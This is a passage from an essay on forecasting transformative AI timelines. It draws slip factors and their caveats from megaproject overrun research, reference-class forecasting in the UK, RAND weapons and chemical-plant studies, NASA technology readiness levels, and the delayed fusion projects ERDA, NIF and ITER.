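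A little arithmetic shows how sensitive such chains are. If each fault causes r further faults on average, and r is below 1, the expected total from a single fault is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

With r at 0.5, one fault leads to an average of 2 faults, counting itself. The average rises to 10 at 0.9 and to 100 at 0.99. Even at 0.99, many chains stop after a fault or two, and the high average comes from a few that spread through the whole system. Two projects whose managers see the same obstacles could therefore carry very different risks.

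The researchers combine this with self-organised criticality, an idea from physics. The usual illustration is a sandpile that grows steeper grain by grain, until one more grain can set off a slide of any size. In their computer simulation, a problem in one component could set off chain reactions large enough to cause substantial overruns. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish that real projects failed this way.

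If the explanation is right, delays are not independent, and a forecaster who treats them as independent will make the tail too thin. It is less clear how far this applies to dates, because ten teams can repair ten components at once, which costs ten times as much as one repair but needn't take ten times as long. Little concluded that the delays at his company followed a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail than a power law.

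### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

When the owner of the Channel tunnel offered shares to the public, it told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances during construction. Flyvbjerg reports that construction went 80% over budget. The allowance may have been an honest guess, but the company also had a reason to keep it small, because it was selling shares.

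Flyvbjerg thinks some forecasters are sincerely too optimistic, an error related to the planning fallacy, while others deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits because their project is competing for money. If several cities want the same railway grant, the one that submits a realistic budget is likely to lose, and planners have admitted in interviews that forecasts are skewed for this reason. Better methods alone won't help much when the people using them don't want an accurate answer. Flyvbjerg therefore wants independent bodies to check forecasts and promoters to bear the financial risk of their own figures. He also suggests criminal penalties for people who repeatedly mislead.

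He rejects a third explanation, that forecasters simply lacked good data and models. Such errors should make some forecasts too high and others too low, and should shrink with experience. Most of the cost forecasts were too low, and 70 years of records showed no improvement.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction, attacked this body of work in 2018, calling some of its findings "myths" and "fake news". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in a similar tone the same year in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*. The two sides disagreed on three points of substance.

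One criticism was about sampling. The original 2002 study covered 258 transport projects, and the critics said a representative sample would have needed 383. They also accused Flyvbjerg's team of picking convenient cases. The team replied, correctly, that the size of a large population has almost no effect on the sample size needed, and said they had included every project with reliable data. Later samples of 806 and 2,062 projects gave similar results. The team had already conceded in 2002 that their sample was probably unrepresentative. They believe this makes their figures too low, because managers of badly run projects are less likely to release their accounts. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect, and a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't settle the question.

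The critics also objected that Flyvbjerg's team measures overruns from the budget at the decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui preferred to measure from the signing of the contract, which would usually give smaller overruns because planners know more by then. The team's reply is convincing on this point. A contract price is the right baseline for judging a builder, but someone deciding whether to build needs to know how wrong the earlier budget tends to be, as does anyone forecasting from an even earlier stage.

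The hardest disagreement to settle is about what causes overruns. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blame changes of scope and the complexity of large projects, and deny that bias is the root cause. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that errors from these sources would be random and would average out. Their argument is weaker than they suggest, because a project can finish at most 100% early but several hundred per cent late, so a forecaster who always gave an honest median would still see overruns on average. The IT projects in the table above roughly fit this pattern, with a median delay of zero and an average delay of 28%.

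Lopsidedness can't fully explain the overruns, however. In the 2002 study 86% of projects went over budget, but only about half should have if the estimates were honest medians. An earlier study that Love co-wrote found overruns in 95% of cases. Selection may explain part of this. If estimates err at random in both directions and governments approve the projects that look cheapest, they will mostly approve those whose estimates were too low, even if everyone was honest. Flyvbjerg makes a related point about the "survival of the unfittest" among large projects. Cantarelli and colleagues consider the science far from settled, and cite a 2022 article in which Ika, Love and Pinto argue that bias and error both contribute.

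A planner can use the correction without knowing what caused past overruns, provided that the next project is subject to the same causes. The cause matters when someone applies the correction to a different kind of forecast. If much of the overrun came from promoters who needed approval, a forecast by an outsider with nothing to gain from an early date should need a smaller correction.

### Has it made forecasts better?

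The UK began requiring corrections for optimism in 2003, and *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park 2021) compares forecasts from before and after the change. Before it, 50 large public projects had gone over budget by an average of 38%. The average overrun was 5% among 39 transport projects approved and finished afterwards. Park also looked at 68 American transport projects from the same years, whose planners used a different method. British budgets were meant to be sufficient half the time, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. American budgets were meant to be sufficient 70% of the time, but 53% of the projects stayed within them.

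This is the best evidence that the method works in practice, but it has several weaknesses. The 50 earlier projects were not all transport projects. The later group includes only projects finished before 2019, so it omits, for example, any project approved in 2012 and still under construction in 2019. This probably makes the average too favourable. Beating the British target may also have been luck. If each of 39 projects had a 50% chance of staying within budget, 24 or more would do so about one time in ten. The American shortfall is much harder to explain by chance.

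Individual British forecasts also remained poor, with overruns ranging from −58% to +176% and more spread out than the American ones. The correction seems to have removed most of the average error without making it much clearer which projects would go wrong. The students in the computer exercise showed the same pattern after they had considered their usual behaviour.

Park's results are also relevant to deliberate understatement. Flyvbjerg had expected the method to help little where promoters understate costs on purpose, while Kahneman told Park that the method would help if an independent agency did the checking. The British improvement fits Kahneman's view somewhat better. Among the older projects, traditional public ones overran by 47% on average, and those with private investment by 1%. We would expect such a gap if understatement had been common, though only 11 of the older projects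 were privately financed.

The department's guidance, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), still requires adjustments for optimism in cost estimates to take an outside view. According to Park, however, the department applied reference-class forecasting only to costs, so even the British experience doesn't show whether the method improves forecasts of completion dates.

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on reference-class forecasting, published up to 2025. Most of the papers that compared it with conventional methods favoured it. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, for example, it improved cost forecasts, and it did best before the design was complete. But in most such tests, researchers apply the correction retrospectively, to projects whose outcome they already know, when nobody had an incentive to game it.

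The review also describes several failures and mixed results:

- In Denmark, Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, followed a multibillion-kroner programme to replace railway signals and found that the method did not make its cost estimate more accurate. Themsen's explanation is that the people who applied the correction had interests of their own.
- A study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found no urgent need for the method, because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.
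- For the decommissioning of nine American nuclear plants, conventional estimates sometimes did better at moderate levels of confidence. Reference-class forecasting tended to do better when planners wanted more protection against overruns.
- Applied to 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank, it would have prevented some bad dams and also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

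The last result shows that a correction can be too pessimistic for the decision at hand. A bigger allowance isn't automatically a safer one.

People can also adapt to the correction. A promoter who knows that an official will add 40% can submit a lower estimate. The project then overruns by more, its record goes into the database, and the next correction is larger. Conversely, builders given a generous budget can spend more because the money is available.

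Some newer methods combine the outside view with details of the case. Bordley (2014) started with a reference class and updated it with a model of the project. In simulations, the combination had smaller errors than either part alone. Zani and Adey (2025) give more weight to past cases with the most relevant records. Cantarelli and colleagues find these hybrid methods promising but barely tested, often on a handful of projects.

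Love and Jeffrey Pinto, one of the review's authors, also raise a more basic objection. They argue that records can measure known risks but not "unknown unknowns", which nobody could have modelled in advance. This seems only half right. Like the totals for the neighbours' kitchens, the records of past railways already include surprises, so the correction allows for new ones if they are about as common and as costly as before. It can't allow for kinds of surprise that never occurred in any project in the class.

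The main problem with applying these overruns to transformative AI is that it has no agreed design or approved schedule, so there is no planned duration to multiply. Every railway and computer system in these records had a design, a budget and a promised date, and a 20% delay means that the project took 20% longer than planned. A forecaster who says "about ten years" may already have allowed for delays, or may have added up only the visible obstacles, and multiplying by 1.2 in both cases would ignore that difference.

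## How far research projects slip when the technology is new

Railways are also a poor match for AI because people have built thousands of them. Weapons, spacecraft and novel chemical plants are closer, since their planners had to guess how long it would take to make something work for the first time. The planners also promised dates or levels of output, so researchers have measured how far the projects fell short. Some studies also compare projects that needed a lot of new technology with projects that needed little.

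### Weapons

RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, was studying this question by the 1950s. *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962) compared early forecasts of when ten weapon systems would enter service with the actual dates. All ten were late, by an average of 2 years. They took between 1.1 and 2.5 times as long as forecast, with an average of 1.5. Where the records were unclear, Marshall and Meckling chose the dates that made the error smaller, so the true delays may have been longer.

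They report that ambitious projects ran later than modest ones, but they break down only the costs. Technical experts rated how big an advance each of 22 systems had attempted. Two analysts then separately adjusted the growth in production costs for inflation and for changes in the number ordered.

| Size of advance | Systems | Average cost, as a multiple of the early estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3–1.4 |
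| Medium | 6 | 1.7–1.8 |
| Large | 10 | 3.4–5.0 |

The experts may have remembered which projects had gone badly, which would exaggerate the pattern. The ambitious systems in the last row also varied widely, from slightly under the estimate to seven times over it, even on the lower set of figures.

Cost and schedule estimates were so far off partly because the military rarely accepted lower performance. Missing a performance target hurt contractors more than missing a deadline, so when a design ran into trouble they took longer and spent more. Marshall and Meckling mention a guidance system that was meant to weigh a few hundred pounds but weighed a ton, and a programme that planned for 15 test articles and needed 45. Forecasts of AI milestones also fix the performance in advance, so if a superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than expected, it will arrive later or cost more.

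Delays of this size have persisted. *Acquisition Cost Experience and Predictability* (Harman, 1971) compared American programmes of the 1950s and 1960s and found almost no net change, although cost estimates had become somewhat less biased. A past review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, found that major weapons programmes that had delivered something usable took 11 years on average instead of the planned 8 (quoted in Liberty Nation's *Pentagon Ponderously Slow to Field Weapons*). That is a slip factor of about 1.4, close to the 1.5 from the 1950s.

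In 2025 GAO reported that the expected time from a major weapons programme's start to its first usable version had grown by 18 months in one year, to almost 12 years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average at over 12 years and projects that it will keep rising. Several programmes have postponed tests and other interim steps without changing the delivery date, and others have missed a date without setting a new one. Slip factors calculated from the current official dates would therefore be too low.

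The 2026 review also covers a fast track that the Pentagon created for projects it wants to complete within five years. Of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology. In seven of the eight current programmes that GAO examined, the technology is still immature.

### Spacecraft and technology readiness levels

"Immature" here means having a low technology readiness level. NASA introduced these levels in the 1980s as a scale from 1 to 9 that describes how far engineers have got in showing that a technology works. In *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) compared the levels of 28 NASA programmes at the start with how much longer each programme took than first planned.

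| Level | What engineers have achieved | Average delay of programmes that started here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principles | No programmes |
| 2 | Worked out a concept or a use | No programmes |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function is possible | No programmes |
| 4 | Made components work in a laboratory | 78% |
| 5 | Made components work in realistic conditions | 57% |
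| 6 | Made a prototype work in realistic conditions, on the ground or in space | 20% |
| 7 | Made a prototype of the whole system work in space | 19% |
| 8 | Finished the system and passed it for flight | 7% |
| 9 | Flown it on successful missions | No programmes |

A spacecraft's components are often at different technology readiness levels. Dubos and colleagues averaged these levels, giving more weight to expensive components, and rounded down, so a programme with an average of 4.62 counts as level 4.

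The biggest drop comes between levels 5 and 6, when engineers first have a prototype and not just separate parts. Most of the surprises may therefore come from putting the parts together, but there were fewer than six programmes per level on average, so one badly delayed programme could change a row a lot. At every level, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time. Dubos and colleagues suspect that the punctual programmes at levels 4 and 5 had slack in their schedules from the start, but had no data to check this.

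To see what these figures imply, take two teams that each plan to finish in four years. One starts with components that have worked only in a laboratory (level 4), and the other with a finished system that is ready to fly (level 8). The average delays give:

Immature technology: 4 × 1.78 = 7.1 years

Mature technology: 4 × 1.07 = 4.3 years

The range of delays matters more than the average. Dubos and colleagues also fitted a curve to the worst delay at each level, which is about 209% at level 4 and 21% at level 8. On that curve, the immature project could take as long as 12.4 years and the mature one 4.9, though either could finish in about four. Immature technology therefore makes the latest finish in the forecast much later but barely changes the earliest. Applying the slip factors for the ten weapons to the same plan gives a range of 4.4 to 10 years, with an average of 6.

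Dubos and colleagues turn the delays into safety margins, much as planners do in reference-class forecasting. At level 6, for example, a team that wants an 80% chance of finishing on time would need to add 43% to its estimate, which turns four years into 5.7. This margin is poorly supported because the sample was too small to show how the delays are distributed. The researchers assumed a bell curve and estimated its width from the gap between the best and worst cases. Real delays are probably more lopsided, so the largest margins may be too small. Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, later re-examined several of their claims, including the one about the bell curve.

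No programme in the sample started below level 4 on the scale. Marshall and Meckling likewise left out basic research and early exploratory work, such as the development of the first jet engine and the transistor, though they say this work is no less uncertain. If AI companies already have all the ideas they need and only have to make them work at scale, a slip factor between 1.5 and 1.8 is a reasonable starting point for a plan that contains no slack. These records provide no slip factor for the time needed to find a new idea, if transformative AI still requires one.

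### Why NASA's recent record looks better

NASA's current projects seem to slip far less. GAO's *NASA* (2026) covers 18 major projects that were building and testing their designs, and only two of them slipped during the year, by two months in total. In GAO's *NASA* (2025), three of 18 had slipped. But an early review from the same series, reposted as the National Space Society's *Government Accountability Office released NASA Assessments of Selected Large-Scale Projects*, found that 10 of 13 projects had grown in cost, schedule or both, and that those ten were launching 11 months late on average. Many of the projects had trouble developing new technologies or adapting old ones.

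NASA may have become better at this. But the figures also depend on when measurement starts. By the time a project is building and testing its design, its engineers have usually dealt with much of the new technology, so it is higher on the readiness scale than a project that is just beginning. The early review also warns that some cost growth did not count because it happened before NASA last revised its official estimate.

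Agency-wide totals are even harder to interpret. GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024) reports that the combined delay of all major projects fell from 20.9 years to 14.5 in one year, mainly because of two projects, the Space Launch System rocket and its ground equipment. In the 2026 review, the total rose by about 11 months, from 13.1 years to 14, although the projects under construction had slipped by only two months. Most of the rise presumably came from changes in which projects GAO counted.

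### Chemical plants and the number of new steps

A readiness level describes how mature a technology is, but not how much of it is new. The most useful study of newness is *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), written at RAND for the US Department of Energy. The department wanted to know how far it could trust estimates for plants that would make fuel from coal and shale. Few such plants existed, so the study used data on 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants in the United States and Canada, most of which used some technology for the first time.

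A plant of this kind processes material in a series of steps. The researchers counted the steps in each plant that nobody had used commercially before. They then compared the plant's output in its second six months, when the usual startup problems should be over, with the output its designers had intended. Nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of the intended output, while those with at least one new step averaged 66%. Many of the worst performers never reached their intended output.

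A regression on 43 of the plants gave this formula:

output = 85.8 − 9.7 × new steps + 0.33 × known flows − 4.1 × waste problems − 17.9 if the plant handles solids

"Known flows" is the percentage of the equations for heat and materials that engineers could take from earlier plants rather than calculate from theory. "Waste problems" is a rating from 0 to 5 of how much trouble the developers had with waste.

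Two plants might both handle liquids and have a waste rating of 2, but one has a single new step and 80% of its flows known, while the other has four new steps and 25% of its flows known.

85.8 − 9.7 + 26.4 − 8.2 ≈ 94% of intended output

85.8 − 38.8 + 8.3 − 8.2 ≈ 47% of intended output

The number of new steps in a plant predicted its output better than the share of steps that were new, and much better than the share of the budget spent on new technology. For predicting costs, the budget share was the best measure of novelty. Merrow and colleagues explain the output result by the way the steps depend on one another. If any major step fails, part or all of the plant stops, so adding ten proven steps to three new ones does little to reduce the risk. For an AI forecast, this suggests counting the things that must work for the first time rather than being reassured by how much already works.

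The term for known flows may reflect where the new steps fall in the process. Engineers can calculate almost all the flows from experience if only the last of ten steps is new, but if the first step is new, they have to guess what comes out of it, and every later calculation depends on that guess. Merrow and colleagues could not test this explanation directly because they hadn't recorded where the new steps were. If they are right, a new step can create unseen obstacles in parts of the plant that everyone thought they understood.

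The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in output, which is suspiciously high. The researchers had about 400 pieces of information on each of only 43 plants, and they tried many of them before settling on four. A formula chosen this way nearly always fits the data used to choose it better than it fits new cases. In addition, company engineers rated the waste problems after the plants were running, when they already knew how the plants had performed.

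The study also contains some figures on time, which matter here because output doesn't measure delay. The companies planned to spend an average of about three and a half months on start-up, but it took an average of seven. Research and development averaged 25 months but took 170 for one plant, while construction averaged 24 months and never took more than 53. A later RAND review, *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* (Hess 1985), concluded that sorting out the basic performance problems of an innovative plant typically takes four or five years. A plant can therefore be officially complete years before the technology does what its designers promised.

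The companies were mostly spending their own money, which gave them reason to forecast honestly. Merrow and colleagues therefore expected less deliberate understatement than in weapons contracts, where earlier work, including Peck and Scherer's *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962), had examined the incentives. The plants' early cost estimates still averaged about half the final cost. Inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather, which people in the industry often blamed, explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall. The researchers could predict most of the rest from how much of the technology was new, how complex the plant was and how much planning the company had done.

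This is encouraging for anyone who has to set an allowance for unseen obstacles. The number of new steps roughly indicated how much trouble to expect, even though the engineers couldn't have listed the problems in advance.

### When money buys time

Forty years later, one of the researchers, Edward Merrow, reached a different conclusion about schedules using far more data. He now runs Independent Project Analysis, a consultancy that advises companies on large projects. *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (Merrow, 2024) draws on just under 1,300 industrial projects with some new technology. New steps still raised costs and made plants harder to run, but they had no apparent link with schedule slips.

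Merrow attributes this to how companies treat such projects. Nearly half of the projects with significantly new technology had permission to spend extra to finish sooner, compared with about 30% of all projects. The new-technology projects also tended to have high priority and plenty of staff. The explanation is plausible, but Merrow doesn't report a comparison between projects with similar budgets and priority, which would test it.

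Some of the delay may also have shifted to the period after completion. Each new connection between proven technologies that nobody had connected before added about half a month to start-up and reduced output in the following months by 4.7% of the intended level. The 1981 study found no effect of new connections on output, probably because its 43 plants were too few to show one.

In one of Merrow's examples of such a problem, a company planned to use wind power to make hydrogen and then bind the hydrogen to another chemical for transport. Late in the planning, someone asked whether the chemical plant could slow down quickly enough when the wind dropped. If it couldn't, it would face an emergency shutdown, and the project had no large source of backup power. The company would then have to buy expensive batteries or diesel generators, or start again with a different design. The data to answer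 this already existed, but the team didn't have it, and this alone delayed the planning by more than six months.

AI companies resemble the well-funded projects in Merrow's data because they spend heavily and are racing one another. This is a reason to use smaller slip factors for obstacles that extra money can overcome, such as a shortage of engineers or computing power. It is less relevant to obstacles that require a new idea, because doubling the budget may not produce one sooner.

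Commercial pressure doesn't reliably keep development on time either. McKinsey's *R&D that's on time and on budget* reports that more than 80% of 1,600 computer chip design projects were late. The average overrun was about 30%, and a project was almost as likely to overrun by 80% as to finish on time. McKinsey sells forecasting services, and it doesn't break the figures down by how new the designs were. Still, we might expect chip companies to do better, since they have designed many chips before and lose sales when a new one is late.

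Merrow's data also show that planners budgeted too little for new technology, even though they knew it was riskier. Each new step raised the average cost overrun by 3.1%, but planners increased the contingency by only 0.3% of the estimate, about a tenth as much. Merrow blames office politics more than ignorance, but an independent forecaster who relies on these planners' estimates will underestimate costs too.

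### Projects that never finish

Most of these slip factors come from projects that finished. Marshall and Meckling had cost data on 22 weapons, some cancelled or incomplete, but they could measure a delay only if the weapon had entered service. Merrow, Phillips and Myers measured output after start-up, so a plant abandoned during construction could not appear in their data. They also let companies help choose which plants to include, and dropped 14 of the original 58 because important data were missing.

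Studies of completed plants leave out cancelled projects, which can be very late. In 1997 the US Department of Energy began a project to build a plutonium disposal plant in South Carolina. ENR's *Halted MOX Plant Prompts Project Management Scrutiny* reports that the expected completion date slipped by 32 years and the estimated cost rose from $4.8 billion to $17.2 billion before the department scrapped the project.

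Suppose ten projects are each scheduled to take four years. Eight finish, after 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 10 years, and the sponsors cancel the other two after 10 years.

| | Finished projects only | All ten projects |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 5.5 years | 6 years |
| Average duration | 6 years | At least 6.8 years |
| Done within 8 years | 88% | 70% |

Including cancelled projects greatly changes the chance of a long delay but hardly changes the median, which is the same whether those projects would have needed 11 years or 50. If a study reports how many projects were cancelled, a forecaster can count them as later than all the others and still calculate a median, as long as fewer than half were cancelled. The upper end of an 80% interval may then have no definite value.

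Not every cancellation should be counted as a very long delay, because sponsors also cancel projects when something better comes along. Marshall and Meckling describe how the United States was working on intercontinental missiles with air-breathing engines when unexpected progress on hydrogen warheads made ballistic missiles much more useful. An air-breathing missile that never entered service would count as a failed project, but someone forecasting when any missile would carry a warhead between continents would still have seen it happen. Forecasts of transformative AI are also about a milestone, regardless of which company or method reaches it.

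This can make the slip factor of a typical project too pessimistic. If each project has a 20% chance of finishing on time and three independent teams are trying, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

If all three teams need the same missing idea, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance stays close to 20%. Having several AI companies pursue the same goal is therefore more reassuring the more their methods differ.

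### Research that finishes early

Early finishes are also scarce in these records. The most punctual of the ten weapons still had a slip factor of 1.1, and the best programme at each readiness level finished roughly on time. Some teams probably solved their problems early and spent the spare months on improvements or more testing. Unexpected breakthroughs are also mostly missing from the records, because a slip factor requires a planned date and people rarely set one for something they don't expect.

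All ten weapons in Marshall and Meckling's sample were late. They also recall that a decade earlier, American planners had failed to foresee how quickly the Soviet Union would develop nuclear warheads and ballistic missiles. Because those developments had no promised date, their early arrival could not offset the delays in the average.

Nobody has measured how often unplanned successes occur, so there is no figure to subtract from the slip factors. Including them would extend the early side of a forecast, and including cancelled projects would mainly extend the late side. The 80% interval should therefore be wider at both ends than one based only on finished projects.

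## Fusion forecasts and the obstacles they missed

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Physicists have been trying to generate electricity from it since the 1950s, and it is the standard example of a technology that keeps being delayed. Fusion researchers published lists of the remaining steps, with dates, so we can check whether later delays came from obstacles on those lists or from something else.

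### Is fusion always thirty years away?

The old joke is that fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. After 60 years around the field, Turchi (2022) offers a gloomier version in *Fusion power's future*, in which the promised wait for a reactor has always matched the age of the research and so has grown by a decade with each decade of work.

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, compared the joke with published estimates. They searched the literature for phrases such as "years away" and found 45 texts from 1986 to 2022 that gave a number. When a text gave a range, they used the midpoint. They separated estimates for a first demonstration plant, which would send power to the grid, from estimates for a first commercial plant, and fitted a curve to each group. The table shows four points on the demonstration curve, and its last column adds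 the wait to the year to give the predicted date.

| Year | Expected wait for a demonstration plant | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

The implied date for fusion slipped by 29 years between 1992 and 2012, and then stopped moving. It would have slipped by only 20 years if the wait had stayed constant, as in the joke. If the forecasts had been accurate, the wait would have shrunk by a year every year and the date would not have moved.

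Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is wrong and that progress is accelerating, but their data are too weak to support much of this. Before 2000, the demonstration curve depends on a single text from 1989, which put fusion "10 or 20 years away". They also counted jokes as forecasts, reasoning that anyone who repeats a number probably believes it. Of the 26 figures for commercial plants, 11 come from versions of the joke. A straight line fitted to the demonstration figures slopes downwards by about three months a year, but a slope at least that steep would appear about one time in five if there were no trend.

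Much of the recent improvement also comes from private companies, which need to attract investors. Expected dates seem to have slipped badly until about 2010. It is not yet known whether the newer dates will hold.

### A plan that depended on money

The best-known early forecast is better than its reputation. In July 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) set out how to build a demonstration reactor that uses magnets to contain the hot fuel. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* gives five forecasts, each tied to a different level of funding.

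| Funding | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Perhaps never | No total given |
| Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

ERDA worked out the 1998 version in detail. The planners started from the finished reactor and listed 21 areas that needed work, four in physics and 17 in engineering. These ranged from impurities in the fuel to plant maintenance. The planners also allowed for surprises. Good experimental results would bring the date forward to 1995, disappointing ones would delay it to 2005, and poor ones would mean reassessing the whole approach.

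Congress put the goal into law in 1980, but the energy crisis was ending and the money never came. Stephen Dean, who had chaired the planning committee, describes this in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004). Converting the appropriations listed in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) to 1978 dollars shows the size of the funding gap.

| Year | Aggressive plan | What Congress provided |
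|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $410 million | $325 million |
| 1982 | $755 million | $322 million |
| 1995 | $1,041 million | $168 million |
| Total, 1978–1998 | $15.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

The programme received 29% of the planned money and was already short in the first year. Funding stayed roughly level until 1984 and then fell. This best matches the first row of ERDA's table, "perhaps never", so on that reading the forecast was right.

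However, $15.5 billion might not have bought a working reactor by 1998. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, which Congress did pay for, also ran late. ERDA expected it to start in mid-1981, but it produced its first plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens) in December 1982. It did not use its intended fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, until 1993. Rowberg notes that Congress was repeatedly given a date for proving that fusion was feasible, and that the experiments were then delayed. By 2000 Europe and Japan each had large machines of their own, and their combined effort was considerably bigger than the American one, but they had not built a demonstration reactor either.

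The aggressive plan's condition was never met, so we can't tell whether its 1998 date was realistic.

Anyone who uses a conditional forecast also has to estimate whether the condition will hold. Suppose that in 1976 a reactor had a 60% chance of running by 1998 with full funding and a 5% chance without it, and that Congress had a 20% chance of paying in full. The overall chance was:

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%

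A reader who remembered only the first figure would have been far too confident. The same applies to an AI forecast that assumes investment will keep growing.

By 1990 the risk to funding should have been obvious, but a government panel repeated the mistake that year. According to Dean, the panel recommended 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant and assumed that the annual budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Congress provided $244 million that year. Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion's History*, argues that the big rises and falls in support for fusion have always followed outside events, and that scientific success alone has never produced a lasting increase. If so, better experimental results alone would not have saved either schedule.

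### Ten years late at the National Ignition Facility

Funding explains much less of what happened at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a tiny metal can, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outer layer of a capsule in the can, and the recoil crushes the fuel inside. If the fuel gets hot and dense enough, the first fusion reactions heat the remaining fuel so that it fuses too. This is called ignition, and the usual test is whether the fuel releases more energy than the lasers delivered.

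Builders finished the National Ignition Facility's laser in 2009 for $3.5 billion, $1.4 billion over the 1997 estimate. According to Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010), the ignition experiments were due to end in September 2012, a year later than first planned. The facility achieved ignition in December 2022. Measured from the laser's completion, work planned to take about three and a half years took almost fourteen, a slip factor of nearly 4. The average slip factors for weapons and the least mature spacecraft are 1.5 to 1.8.

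Scientists had identified the main dangers long before. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997) identified two major uncertainties. One was how the laser light would interact with the plasma inside the can, which could weaken the X-rays or make them uneven. The other was that small ripples on the capsule could grow as it collapsed and limit how far the fuel compressed. *Study Cautiously Optimistic on Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2005) reported that a panel of independent government advisers had added uneven implosion to these concerns and worried that the first experiments would use too little laser energy.

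A federal review in the summer of 2012 then found the project in trouble for very similar reasons. Crandall (2012), in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, reports that the experiments had reached only 10% of the target on the project's main measure, which combined fusion output with how densely the fuel was packed. The laser itself worked superbly. But three things were going wrong in the target:

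- The X-rays pushed less effectively than expected, so the capsule collapsed too slowly.
- Material from the capsule's shell mixed into the fuel. The mixing became severe at about 300 km a second, when the design required 370.
- The fuel was denser at the poles than elsewhere, which suggested an uneven squeeze.

The first two problems also made each other harder to solve, because driving the capsule faster caused more mixing.

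People could see these obstacles but badly underestimated them, because computer simulations had predicted that the designs would ignite, or at least come close. *The Development of Indirect Drive ICF*, a 2007 talk, cited over three decades of experiments as grounds for trusting the simulations. According to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*, an official at the agency that funded NIF later admitted that the schedule had depended on the simulations being a good guide, and that they weren't.

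Independent experts were less confident, and in April 2010 they told GAO that ignition was unlikely on the first attempt, due later that year. GAO also found that the laboratory had taken four years to act on a recommendation to set up a permanent committee of outside experts.

No single breakthrough solved the problem. Over the following decade researchers changed the target much more than the laser. They replaced the plastic capsules with diamond ones and put less gas in the can, which reduced the interference with the beams. They made smoother capsules with thinner filling tubes, and evened out the squeeze by shifting energy between beams. In August 2021 one shot released about 1.35 megajoules. The successful shot in December 2022 used a thicker capsule and slightly more laser energy, and released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. (The laser drew about a hundred times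 more than this from the electricity grid, so NIF is nowhere near being a power station.)

Crandall's 2012 review already mentions some of this recipe, including smoother capsules, thinner tubes and a plan to try thicker shells with 2 megajoules of laser energy. The team had a reasonable idea of what to try but did not know how many of the changes it would need, or in what combination.

The date of success depends slightly on the definition of ignition. The project set its 2012 measure so that a full score meant 1 megajoule of fusion energy, and the 2021 shot exceeded that. By this standard, ignition was about nine years late instead of ten.

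Pessimistic forecasts deserve the same scrutiny. In May 2016 another federal review, quoted by the American Institute of Physics, said the question was "if" NIF would ignite in its current configuration and "not when". Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start* reports that the review called ignition unlikely within one or two years and uncertain within five. Both judgments held up well, since ignition took another six and a half years. But a reader who wrote the project off after seeing the Physics Today headline *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* would have been wrong. The reviewers who were optimistic in 2012 about ignition within a few years were also wrong.

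### ITER

ITER is a large tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds plasma in place with magnets. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building it in southern France. It is meant to reach a Q of 10, where Q is the ratio of the fusion power produced to the heating power that goes into the plasma.

The project lost about eight years before construction began. Design work followed a meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985, and the partners had planned to decide in 1998 whether to build. Rowberg attributes part of the delay in that decision to technical doubts, some raised by new American work on tokamak theory. Dean attributes the delay mostly to money. Congress pulled the United States out in 1998, though the country later rejoined, and in 2004 the partners still hadn't chosen between a site in France and one in Japan. They signed the agreement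 to build in 2006, with first plasma due in 2016.

That date has since moved three times.

| Plan | First plasma | Fusion with deuterium and tritium | Wait for that fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | 17 years |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | 19 years |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | 15 years |

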